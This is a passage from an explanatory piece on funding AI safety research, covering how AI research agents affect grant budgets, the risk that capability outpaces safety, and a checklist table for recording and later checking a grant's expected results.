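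In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues tested, the agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so more computing wouldn't have rescued the work. For open-ended questions, money is still better spent on people with good judgement. For a well-defined fault, a donor could pay someone to build and validate benchmarks for it, then pay for agents to search for a fix. Good benchmarks and people who notice faults that nobody has measured yet would become more valuable.

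AI companies can use the same agents to make their models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will progress more slowly than capability, because capability research gets quicker and clearer feedback. Safety research could therefore become much cheaper and still fall further behind capability research. Cheap AI-written papers would also make publication counts an even worse measure of what a grant achieved.

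### A checklist for a grant

A funder can avoid some of these problems by writing down its expectations before it pays. The table lists seven things to record and how to check each one two years later.

| Before the grant | Two years later |
|---|---|
| The main result you expect, and the chance of getting it | Did it happen? Of all the grants you gave a 20% chance, did about a fifth succeed? |
| Who should use the result, and what they plan to do without it | Ask them what they did, and look for it in their code, policy or law |
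| What the applicant will do if you say no | Compare the grantee with similar applicants you turned down |
| How you will measure safety, and which capability tests you will run alongside | On the same model, did safety improve more than capability? |
| How the work could speed up AI or help someone misuse it | Has a company used it to release a more powerful model sooner? |
| Which tasks AI could do, and how much you are paying people to do them | Could a smaller budget have bought the same result? |
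| What would persuade you to stop funding the work | If it happened, did you stop? |

Someone who didn't recommend the grant should do the checking. For a $3,000 grant, the first two rows are probably enough. A funder that makes hundreds of small grants could fully review a random tenth of them, which would cost much less than reviewing them all and still show how often its predictions were right.
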